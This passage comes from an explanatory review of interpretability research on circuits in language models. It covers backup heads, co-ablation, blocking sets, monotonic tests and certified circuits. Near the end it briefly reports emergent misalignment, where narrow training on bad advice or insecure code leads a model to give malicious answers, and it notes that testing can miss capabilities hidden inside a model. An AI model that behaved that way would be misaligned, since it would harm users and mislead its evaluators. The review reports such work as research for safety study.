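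Rushing and Nanda also describe a mechanism called anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later component reacts by subtracting 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the formula counts the other 0.7x as self-repair. A few neurons were often responsible for much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the strongest neuron alone made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

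### Eleven heads, removed separately and together

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, return to the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. On their prompts, the intact model's logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. They set the three primary name movers and the eight documented backups to zero in different combinations.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
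|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. The damage from removing the backup heads is 0.30 in the intact model, but 1.02 once the primary heads are gone. Testing the heads one at a time would not reveal this increase.

The primary heads' direct effects contributed 2.52 to the right name's lead. After their removal, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. Gong and colleagues concentrate on the backups, but the other heads changed by slightly more. About half of the compensation came from these other heads, which together had reduced the right name's lead before the removal.

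### The co-ablation score

Conditional co-ablation is a way to find backups. For a set S of primary heads, it measures how much more each other head u matters after the removal of S:

comp(u, S) = E(z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})) − E(z(∅) − z({u}))

z(M) is the model's logits after the set M is removed, so z(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, is the intact model's logits. E measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over the prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount gives an E of zero and doesn't affect the model's predictions.

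Suppose there are only two possible words, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If removing a head lowers the first word's logit by d, then E = 0.8 × 0.2 × d². Removing a backup head might lower the logit by 0.5 in the intact model and by 1.5 once the primary heads are gone, so the backup head scores 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32. A head whose removal lowers the logit by 2 in both cases scores 0, because its importance hasn't changed.

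Gong and colleagues prove that some backups can't be found by the usual measurements on the intact model. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not. Let b be a backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it, and let w be a push towards the right answer. The model's output is

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

A third, irrelevant component also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The backup and the irrelevant component therefore have the same activity, gradient and ablation effect, and any score computed from those three numbers is the same for both. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Ablating the backup then removes w, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing, so the co-ablation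 score distinguishes them.

The bracket is an OR gate, since it equals 1 whenever q or b does. Swapping q and b leaves the formula unchanged, so the proof also applies to two routes that coexist in normal operation.

### How well co-ablation works

Gong and colleagues scored the rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard scores computed on the intact model. Measuring each head's importance only after removing the primary heads gave 0.758, so comparing importance before and after the removal improved the ranking substantially. A gradient-based score that made the same comparison reached 0.938.

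The ranking was less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups. Other measurements of the intact model were also useful. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the primary heads gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. These results don't contradict the proof, which covers only activity, gradients and single ablations. But the attention ranking works only if researchers already know what a name mover attends to.

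Gong and colleagues checked whether the selected heads sustained the behaviour by removing the primary heads while holding the top eight at their intact activity, so that these eight couldn't respond to the removal. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90. It fell by 0.57 when they held the documented backups fixed instead, and by an average of 0.27, with wide variation, when they held eight random heads fixed.

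They also tested whether the heads filled a gap in the known circuit by measuring incompleteness, the difference between the effect of removing the primary heads from the circuit and the effect of removing them from the full model. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.24 after adding the eight selected heads, and 0.50 after adding eight random heads. Adding heads chosen only by their importance after the removal lowered it further, to 0.18, but removing those heads had quite different effects from removing the documented backups. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right heads.

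No model other than GPT-2 small has documented backups, so tests on other models are less direct. In eight models with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, and ten more heads selected by co-ablation. On average, this did 6.7 times as much damage as when the ten additional heads were chosen at random. However, choosing them with a standard gradient score computed on the intact model gave a factor of 6.9, so co-ablation's large advantage in GPT-2 small may not carry over to other models.

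### Why the method needs a known primary set

A head is a backup only relative to the heads it replaces, so the score is undefined until a researcher supplies that set of heads, S. Guessing S doesn't work. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth and in how much their removal disrupted the model. With these as S, the average ROC-AUC was about 0.40, worse than chance. A partly correct set can be enough, since one primary head alone gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the result to 0.74.

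Researchers already knew the primary heads in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had studied the circuit in detail. For a new behaviour, they would have to find the primary heads with an ordinary circuit search. That search could miss a primary head that has a very good backup, because removing the head would barely change the output.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a fixed opposition that was already there. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

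They then changed the core's activity by controlled amounts. If a core neuron's activity is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

Suppose the neuron's activity is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Leaving the activity at 3 is a dose of +1. Setting it to 2 is a dose of 0, which removes the neuron's information about the answer. Setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, which reverses that information. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −2, twice the dose that reverses the information.

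The dose in an ordinary ablation therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose it. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 over a balanced set of prompts, but the dose can be large for a pair whose two activities are close together. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement supplies the replacement. This variation could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

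Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 later directions. A direction is a fixed pattern that a neuron, or part of a head or MLP, writes into the residual stream with varying strength. They chose directions that raise or lower the scores of words such as "truth" and "lie". To find a direction's contribution E at a given dose, they replaced its activity with its activity on the partner statement, dosing the core there as well, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. E is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found that

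E = own + γλ

The slope, γ, is how strongly the direction depends on the core. The intercept, own, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of those, and Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights because they push against whatever the core favours. The other 16 are relays, which pass on the core's signal. These proportions may not hold for whole models, because the directions were chosen for the words they affect.

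The data here suggest that the response to damage is gradual, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted two doses in between with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The evidence that the response is exactly straight is weaker, because a curve through the same three points predicted the two doses better, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Gong and colleagues' own results are also consistent with a gradual response. As they turned the primary heads down to zero in four equal steps, the average harm from removing a backup rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

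### Counterweights that act as backups

A negative slope isn't enough to tell whether a direction is a backup. The table uses the fitted values for three neurons that all count as counterweights.

| Neuron in | own | γ | E at dose +1 (intact) | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.848 | −0.195 | +0.458 |
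| Mistral-7B | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |

The Qwen neuron opposes the right verdict at all three doses. Neutralising the core raises its contribution by 1.162, which would count as compensation in a study of self-repair, but the neuron still opposes the right verdict. It starts to support that verdict only at doses beyond −1, which push the core past a full reversal. The Gemma neuron pushes against the core whichever verdict the core favours, so it supports the right verdict only when the core favours the wrong one. The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict once the core's information is gone, as a dormant backup would. It also follows the dose law.

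The intercept is therefore a better guide than the slope to whether a direction can act as a backup. It is negative for 33 of the 52 counterweights, so these still oppose the right verdict when the core is neutral. It is positive for the other 19, but 12 of these are in Llama-3-8B, where no intercept exceeds 0.006. So on this task, counterweights compensate mostly by opposing the right verdict less, though a few look like real backups.

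Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three primary name movers as the core. This core could affect ten later heads in the published circuit. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was head 7 in layer 10, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times the size of the next largest. This head also ends the three-edge core described earlier.

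But head 6 in layer 10 showed no measurable response to dosing. Gong and colleagues use this head as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the primary heads. The two papers measure contributions differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Their interventions also differ. Zeroing the heads stops them from copying names, whereas a dose mixes the core's activity on two prompts, and the core copies a name on both, so the copying never stops altogether. A backup that responds to the absence of any copied name would react to zeroing but not to a dose.

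Rushing and Nanda proposed a similar mechanism, in which an earlier component signals that a name needs copying, the first suitable head copies it, and later heads copy it only if the signal remains. They observed that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text, so these heads are active even when nothing has been removed. Neither of the 2026 papers tests this explanation for head 6, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out components that switch on only under ablation.

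### A second pathway, or part of the first?

Removing a component can lower the right answer's score by the same amount whether the component has a counterweight or a backup. Suppose a component P adds 1.0 to that score. In one model, a counterweight subtracts 0.7 in response to P. In another, a backup adds nothing while P is present and 0.7 once P is gone. Removing P lowers the score by 0.3 in both models.

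| | Model with a counterweight | Model with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Score when intact | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Score without P | 0 | 0.7 |
| Score without the other component | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score without either | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing P | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-repair by the formula | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Removing P reduces the behaviour by 0.3 in both models, and the self-repair formula gives 0.7 in both. But none of the behaviour survives in the model with a counterweight, while most of it survives in the model with a backup.

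A released counterweight is not a second sufficient pathway, because it can't produce the answer alone. It responds to P, so it belongs to the same mechanism, but P's pathway doesn't need it and works better without it. Its release can still help a behaviour survive P's removal. Suppose a weaker pathway adds 0.5 throughout. When P is removed, the counterweight goes from −0.7 to 0 and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the weaker pathway now produces the answer alone. If the counterweight had stayed at −0.7, the score would have been −0.2 and the model would have got the answer wrong. In the language of sufficient causes, the counterweight's release is a background condition for the weaker pathway.

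If the compensation comes from a counterweight, testing one component at a time correctly measures what the model loses without P. The result doesn't show that P wrote only 0.3, or that something has taken over its job. Removing the counterweight as well would not weaken the behaviour further, and removing it alone would strengthen the behaviour. If the compensation comes from a backup, the same test is misleading, because P and the backup each look dispensable, like the inputs of an OR gate.

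To tell a backup from a counterweight, researchers can remove P first and then the other component. Co-ablation distinguishes the two because a counterweight's effect shrinks from 0.7 to nothing once P is gone, which makes its score negative, while a backup's effect grows from nothing to 0.7. By contrast, when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their direct effect, the top eight repeatedly included head 7 in layer 10, the strongest counterweight. Showing that joint removal does more damage than the separate removals added together isn't enough, because that is true in both models. With the counterweight, the joint loss is 0.3, while the separate losses of 0.3 and −0.7 add up to −0.4.

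By this test, GPT-2 small has real backups for the indirect object task. Removing them after the primary heads reduced the right name's lead by a further 1.02, which would not happen if they had merely stopped opposing the answer. But with all eleven heads removed, the lead was still about 1.27, and the model chose the right name on 71% of the prompts. The primary and backup heads together are therefore not a blocking set, and other components must supply the remaining lead.

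## What would show that no other pathway exists?

If researchers look for a second pathway and find none, they may have searched too narrowly. Removal experiments can support a stronger conclusion. If removing a set of components stops a behaviour, it may follow that every pathway uses at least one of them, including pathways nobody has looked for. But this follows only if the test for sufficiency is monotonic, and the usual tests on language models may not be.

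### Blocking sets

A blocking set contains at least one component of every sufficient pathway, so removing the whole set stops them all. In the earlier model, H occurs given (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E). To stop the D–E pathway, we have to remove D or E. To stop the other two, we have to remove either A or both B and C. Combining these choices gives four blocking sets:

{A, D}, {A, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}

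Every other blocking set is one of these with extra components.

Neuroscientists had the same idea before researchers applied it to language models. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) call such groups of neurons vital sets. They cite an experiment on fruit flies in which suppressing one pair of neurons eliminated certain feeding behaviours.

A test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that for such a test, blocking sets and sufficient circuits determine each other. A smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is therefore a smallest sufficient circuit, and a smallest set that shares a component with every sufficient circuit is a smallest blocking set.

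In the model, {A, B}, {A, C} and {D, E} are the only pairs that share a member with each of the four blocking sets. The pair {A, D}, for example, has no member in common with {B, C, E}. Someone who knew only the blocking sets could therefore work out the three pathways.

### What one removal can prove

If the model fails after researchers remove a set of components R, and the test is monotonic, then every sufficient set S must share at least one component with R. Otherwise, removing R would leave all of S in place. Since S passes on its own, it would also pass together with the other remaining components, but the model without R failed.

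If the test is monotonic, one experiment covers every sufficient set, and researchers don't have to list them. Otherwise, they would have to try every subset of the remaining components.

The opposite result, that the model passes without R, needs no such assumption, because the remaining components are then a sufficient set that avoids R. This is why the eleven primary and backup name movers in GPT-2 small are not a blocking set if a circuit only has to be right on most prompts.

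Even with a monotonic test, a blocking set doesn't show that there is only one pathway. Removing {A, D} stops H, so every pathway contains A or D, but the pathways A–B and D–E share no components.

The argument applies to the two low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the indirect object task. Each works alone, and removing either one from the full model cuts accuracy to about 46%. If the test is monotonic, every accurate circuit must share at least one connection with the first circuit and at least one with the second. The two circuits share 96 connections, which is consistent with this.

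This constraint is weak because circuits of this size would share dozens of connections by chance. It doesn't identify which connections matter, and different circuits could share different ones. A great many circuits with little overlap could still exist. The constraint also applies only to these prompts and to zero ablation, and it depends on whether the test is monotonic.

### How monotonicity fails

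Hadad and colleagues describe a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), so its output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components are

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

v₆ = 0

In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four input combinations when the other components are absent.

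| Components kept | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| All six | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₁, v₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | No |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ | Yes |
| v₂, v₄ | x₂ | Yes |
| All except v₁ | 0 | No |
| All except v₂ and v₄ | 0 | No |

The circuit {v₁} is faithful, but adding v₂ breaks it and then adding v₃ repairs it, so the test is not monotonic. This means that a network's failure without a circuit no longer proves that no other pathway exists. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both sufficient and share nothing, yet the network fails when either is removed. It then always outputs 0, which is right half of the time.

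The results in GPT-2 small have the same pattern. Each circuit works alone, and the model is right on about 46% of prompts without it. These results can rule out a second sufficient circuit that shares nothing with the first only if the test is monotonic.

The smallest blocking sets, {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}, have three components each. No single component is a blocking set, even though removing any one of v₁ to v₅ stops the full network from working. For example, after removing v₁ alone, we could restore the behaviour by also removing v₃ and v₅.

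### Components that oppose the behaviour

XOR is an extreme case, but any component that can push the output away from the right answer may cause the same problem. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a hypothetical model that adds the outputs of three components. Component A does the whole task, while the second always outputs +1 and the third always outputs −1. A alone gives the right output, but adding just one of the others makes it wrong. Adding both makes it right again, because the +1 and −1 cancel.

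Redundancy alone doesn't cause this problem. In another of their examples, a task requires A and either B₁ or a backup, B₂, which B₁ normally inhibits. Adding a component never turns a pass into a failure here. Removing B₁ leaves the model working, but removing both B₁ and B₂ stops it, which correctly identifies them as a blocking set.

Language models contain many components that reduce the right answer's lead over other answers. If a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 0.5, adding a head that subtracts 0.7 makes the circuit fail. Adding a helpful component can also make a circuit fail if the test requires it to match the full model closely. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and a circuit must score within 0.5 of that. A circuit that scores 4.0 passes, but adding a head that contributes another 0.9 makes it fail.

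Chen and colleagues' results imply that accuracy under zero ablation is not a monotonic test in GPT-2 small, since adding connections to a circuit can lower its accuracy. Without the three-edge core, the full model is right on 31.2% of prompts, so it can be right on at most 62.4% of either half of the prompts (those with the right name first or those with it second). Yet each half has an accurate circuit that contains none of the three edges. The model without the core contains that whole circuit, so the model's other connections must make the circuit much less accurate when they are added.

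The averages support the same conclusion. Without the core, the circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the whole task averaged 52.3% accuracy. The full model without the core contains every connection in those reduced circuits, but its accuracy is 21 points lower.

The 46% figures therefore don't show that every sufficient circuit overlaps with the first. A direct check would be to run the second circuit without the 96 connections it shares with the first. If what remained still chose the right name, it would be a sufficient circuit with no connection in common with the first.

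### Making a test monotonic

Hadad and colleagues show how to construct a monotonic test. The circuit has to pass with every set of values that the other components could take on a chosen range of inputs, not just with zeros or averages. When we add a component to a passing circuit, that component takes its real activity on the current input. The smaller circuit already passed with that value, so the larger circuit passes too.

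The proof requires that the range of inputs supplying the replacement values include every input on which researchers test the circuit. The replacement values must also include every combination of component activities from different inputs, such as one component's activity on one image with another component's on a second image.

The XOR network shows why mixtures matter. If all replacement values come from a single other input, v₁ alone passes the test, because the other components still cancel. Adding v₂ makes the circuit fail, because v₂ has the current value of x₁ while v₃ has the value from the other input, so the test is still not monotonic. It becomes monotonic if v₂ and v₃ can take values from different inputs, because v₁ alone then fails too. Hadad and colleagues took replacement values from one input at a time in their experiments, so their strongest guarantees depend on whether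 the mixture condition holds in those networks.

A monotonic test like this may also require a much larger circuit. If mixtures are allowed, a circuit in the XOR network passes only if it contains all of v₁ to v₅, since any of them could disturb the output if left out. In a language model, a circuit that passes such a test would tend to include counterweights, even though they don't help produce the behaviour.

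With mixtures, the XOR network also has only one minimal circuit. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a general result of this kind about the inputs to a system. If every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set of inputs determines the output. If some combinations never occur, there may be several. For example, if two switches are always both on or both off, we can work out the state of the system from either one. For the same reason, components can look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts.

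### Four grades of minimality

Researchers often call a circuit minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. The examples come from the XOR network under the original test, in which the other components are absent.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | All six components |
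| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ does not. Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of these breaks it. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together does not break it.

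Stronger grades generally take more tests to establish. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit by removing blocks of components of different sizes until it isolates one component that the circuit needs. For the 32,500 connections in GPT-2 small, this would take about 15 tests. A greedy search like ACDC considers each component once. If the test is monotonic, the result is subset-minimal, known in this subject's causal language as a sufficient pathway. If the test isn't monotonic, the search can stop too soon. In Niels and Iván's example, it can't remove any one of the three components, although A alone is enough.

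To find a cardinally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the full model fail. They search for small blocking sets, then compute a smallest set that contains at least one component from each one found. In the A to E model, no single removal stops H, and the only pairs that do are {A, D} and {A, E}. The smallest set with a component from both is {A}, which is not sufficient. Testing triples adds {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}. A smallest set with a component from all four is {A, B}, which is sufficient, so no sufficient circuit can be smaller.

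Even cardinal minimality, the strongest grade, doesn't guarantee that a circuit is unique. All three pathways in the A to E model are cardinally minimal. The XOR network has only one cardinally minimal circuit, but it has four others that are subset-minimal.

### Certified circuits

A circuit that passes on a few inputs might fail on others that are almost identical. Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to rule this out over a continuous range of inputs. Verification software calculates bounds on a network's possible outputs over the whole range. If the bounds are too loose to settle a question, it divides the problem into smaller cases. The software can then prove a claim about infinitely many inputs without running the network on each one.

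To certify a circuit, they proceed as follows.

1. Choose three images of the same kind, and include every image whose pixels differ from one of them by no more than a small amount.
2. Place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and give both the same input. In the copy, set everything outside the circuit to zero.
3. Ask the software to prove that the two scores for the right answer stay within a set distance of each other on all of these images.
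4. Try removing one component at a time, and make the removal permanent only if the software can still prove this.

They compared these circuits with ordinary ones, which had to pass the test only on the three images themselves. Of the four networks, one classifies photographs, one handwritten digits and one traffic signs, and the fourth helps to steer a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the digit network and, in the other three, filters that detect patterns across an image.

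| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that held over the whole range | Average size, ordinary and certified | Average seconds, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 |
| Digits | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

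All the certified circuits held because the search rejected any removal that the software couldn't certify. The failure rate of the ordinary circuits is more informative, although testing on only three images is a low standard. Sampling many slightly altered images might have caught some of the failures. The failure rate also depends on how closely the circuit has to match the model. When circuits for digits only had to preserve half of the right answer's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary ones held.

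Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against changes in the replacement values. They kept the image fixed and let the components outside the circuit take their values from any nearby image. Circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values held in 33% to 63% of cases. These figures exclude cases in which the software ran out of time, which made up 31% of the total for photographs.

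On very small networks, certification took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as the ordinary search. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, while GPT-2 small has 117 million. Hadad and colleagues note that verifying transformers remains a major challenge.

The guarantees also cover only very small changes to the inputs, and the changes to the photographs were almost invisible. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel in the digit images to change five times as much, the certified circuits grew to nearly the whole network, averaging 28.8 of its 34 neurons. A safety claim about a language model would have to cover prompts that differ greatly from one another, and a small range around a few examples wouldn't include them.

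### Computational hardness

Some questions about circuits are hard for any algorithm, though faster software would help. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied such questions for MLPs, treating single neurons as components and removing them by zero ablation.

| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
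| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a blocking set of limited size | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Confirm that removing any few neurons from a given group never changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits of limited size | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of these problems in time polynomial in the size of the network. We can still check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem quickly. If someone proposes a small circuit for one input, we can run it and see whether it works. Checking that a circuit works for all inputs is hard, because it might fail on an input nobody has tried. This is why that version of the problem is in the higher class Σ₂ᵖ.

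Adolfi and colleagues call the solution to the second task a necessary circuit, although it is a blocking set in the sense used here. They also show that finding one remains hard in networks with few layers, and that the standard kinds of approximation don't make it easy.

Some narrower questions are manageable. A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy to find, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that methods like ACDC are well suited to finding this kind of circuit. Confirming that removals don't change the output is also feasible if there are few candidates. Yavuz's twelve neurons were few enough, but the thousands of connections outside a circuit in GPT-2 small are far too many.

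Networks with loops are even harder to analyze. Sharma and Srivastava show that in a recurrent network, even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Finding a smallest sufficient circuit, or the individually necessary neurons, is therefore at least as hard. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, so this result doesn't apply to the circuits discussed here.

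These results all concern the worst case, and a particular network may have a structure that makes the question easy. Simas proves that checking whether a system can do without a single input is coNP-complete in general, but he settled the question for a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier reads sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Because the classifier is a decision tree, he could divide all the combinations into groups with the same prediction and compare the groups. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained neural networks don't generally have such a convenient structure.

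### What sampling can show

Without a proof, researchers can still estimate how often a behaviour survives. Suppose they remove a circuit, run the model on n prompts drawn independently from some distribution, and never see the behaviour. If it actually occurs on a proportion p of such prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

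p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

The prompts also have to be independent. Wang and colleagues generated their indirect object prompts from fifteen templates. If a failure depends on the template and not on the names, 3,000 such prompts amount to only fifteen trials. The limit would then be 18%, even if the templates were drawn at random from all possible templates.

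Sampling circuits works much less well than sampling prompts. Suppose researchers tried 3,000 random sets of 1,200 connections from outside Chen and colleagues' first circuit and none was sufficient. They could conclude that at most about 0.1% of such sets are sufficient, but that could still be more than 10^2,200 circuits. A targeted search is far more likely to find a sufficient circuit, but if it fails, researchers can't set a comparable limit on how common such circuits are.

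The limit on failures applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. In Simas's digit classifier, eleven of the sixteen blocks were enough to recover the prediction on all 510 distinct test images, but fifteen were necessary to recover it on every possible combination. He had also chosen the eleven blocks to fit those images, so the absence of errors on them sets no limit on the failure rate, even for similar images. Testing on fresh prompts from the same distribution would set a limit for that distribution, but not for other kinds of prompts. If 1% of the prompts in real use are of a kind that the researchers never sampled, and the behaviour occurs on all of them, the overall failure rate could be about 1.1% despite a limit of 0.1% in testing.

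## What does sufficiency show about what a model can do and why it acts?

A sufficient circuit is good evidence about what a network can do. It shows that the network contains parts that can produce the behaviour under the tested conditions, even if other circuits can also produce it or the intact model doesn't use this one. It is much weaker evidence about why a model acted as it did, because other pathways may have been sufficient at the same time.

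### Claims of presence

If a model already shows a behaviour, nobody needs a circuit to prove that it can. Evidence that a capability is present matters when the intact model doesn't show the behaviour. For example, a chat model might give no malicious answers in testing but many once researchers change its internal activity, which would mean that testing had missed something that was there.

We should credit the network in such a result only with what the intervention didn't supply. Patched activity may already contain the answer, as it did for the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. In the extreme case, almost any language model would print "Mary" if a researcher wrote "Mary" into its last layer, which proves only that the model can print the word.

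The capacity may also be cruder than the task's name suggests. The three-edge core in GPT-2 small probably just favours the name that occurs less often, so it isn't evidence that the model can identify indirect objects.

### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

Some interventions work through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch one direction in a component's activity and leave the rest alone. If h is the activity on the current input, h′ the activity on another input, and v a direction of length 1, the patched activity is

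h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Their toy network copies its input through three hidden units. On input x, the units have activities x, 0 and x, and the output is their sum with weights 0, 2 and 1. Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that weights the first two units equally.

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
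| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two inputs differ by 4 on the first unit and by nothing on the second, and the patch spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is zero on every input. In ordinary runs the third unit alone produces the output, and the patch leaves it unchanged. The patched output is still 5, which could be mistaken for evidence that the researcher had found where the network stores its input.

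Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where a direction in one MLP layer appeared to encode the order of the two names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the indirect object circuit. They also connected the problem to fact editing, in which researchers alter a few weights so that a model states a new fact. Such edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, and a dormant pathway would explain why. They don't reject the method altogether. On the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the order of the names, and confirmed it with further experiments.

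To check for an illusion, they discard the part of the direction that can't affect later components and patch along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they distrust the original result. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, patching the third unit is plainly right and gives an output of 5, but patching only the part of the third unit's direction that the check keeps gives 1.8.

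Rescaling the retained part to length 1 weakens this counterexample, because the patch in the toy network then gives 5. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does this rescaling, but they expect it to strengthen their case. The rescaled patch also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so the check flags neither direction. A network with a single output number is too simple to settle whether the check works.

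Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2 small. The directions in the MLP layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task with 91.6% accuracy. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. They also reject the word "illusion", because a dormant pathway is a real part of the network.

Both sides could accept the narrower description that the second unit in the toy network can drive the output but no input ever activates it. A pathway that some prompt could activate is a safety risk in ordinary use, while one that only an intervention can activate is a more remote concern, though further training might connect it to something that activates it. To tell these apart, researchers have to check whether the direction is active without an intervention, as several later studies have done.

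### Persona features

The best-known safety example is OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on bad advice or insecure code in one narrow area starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning.

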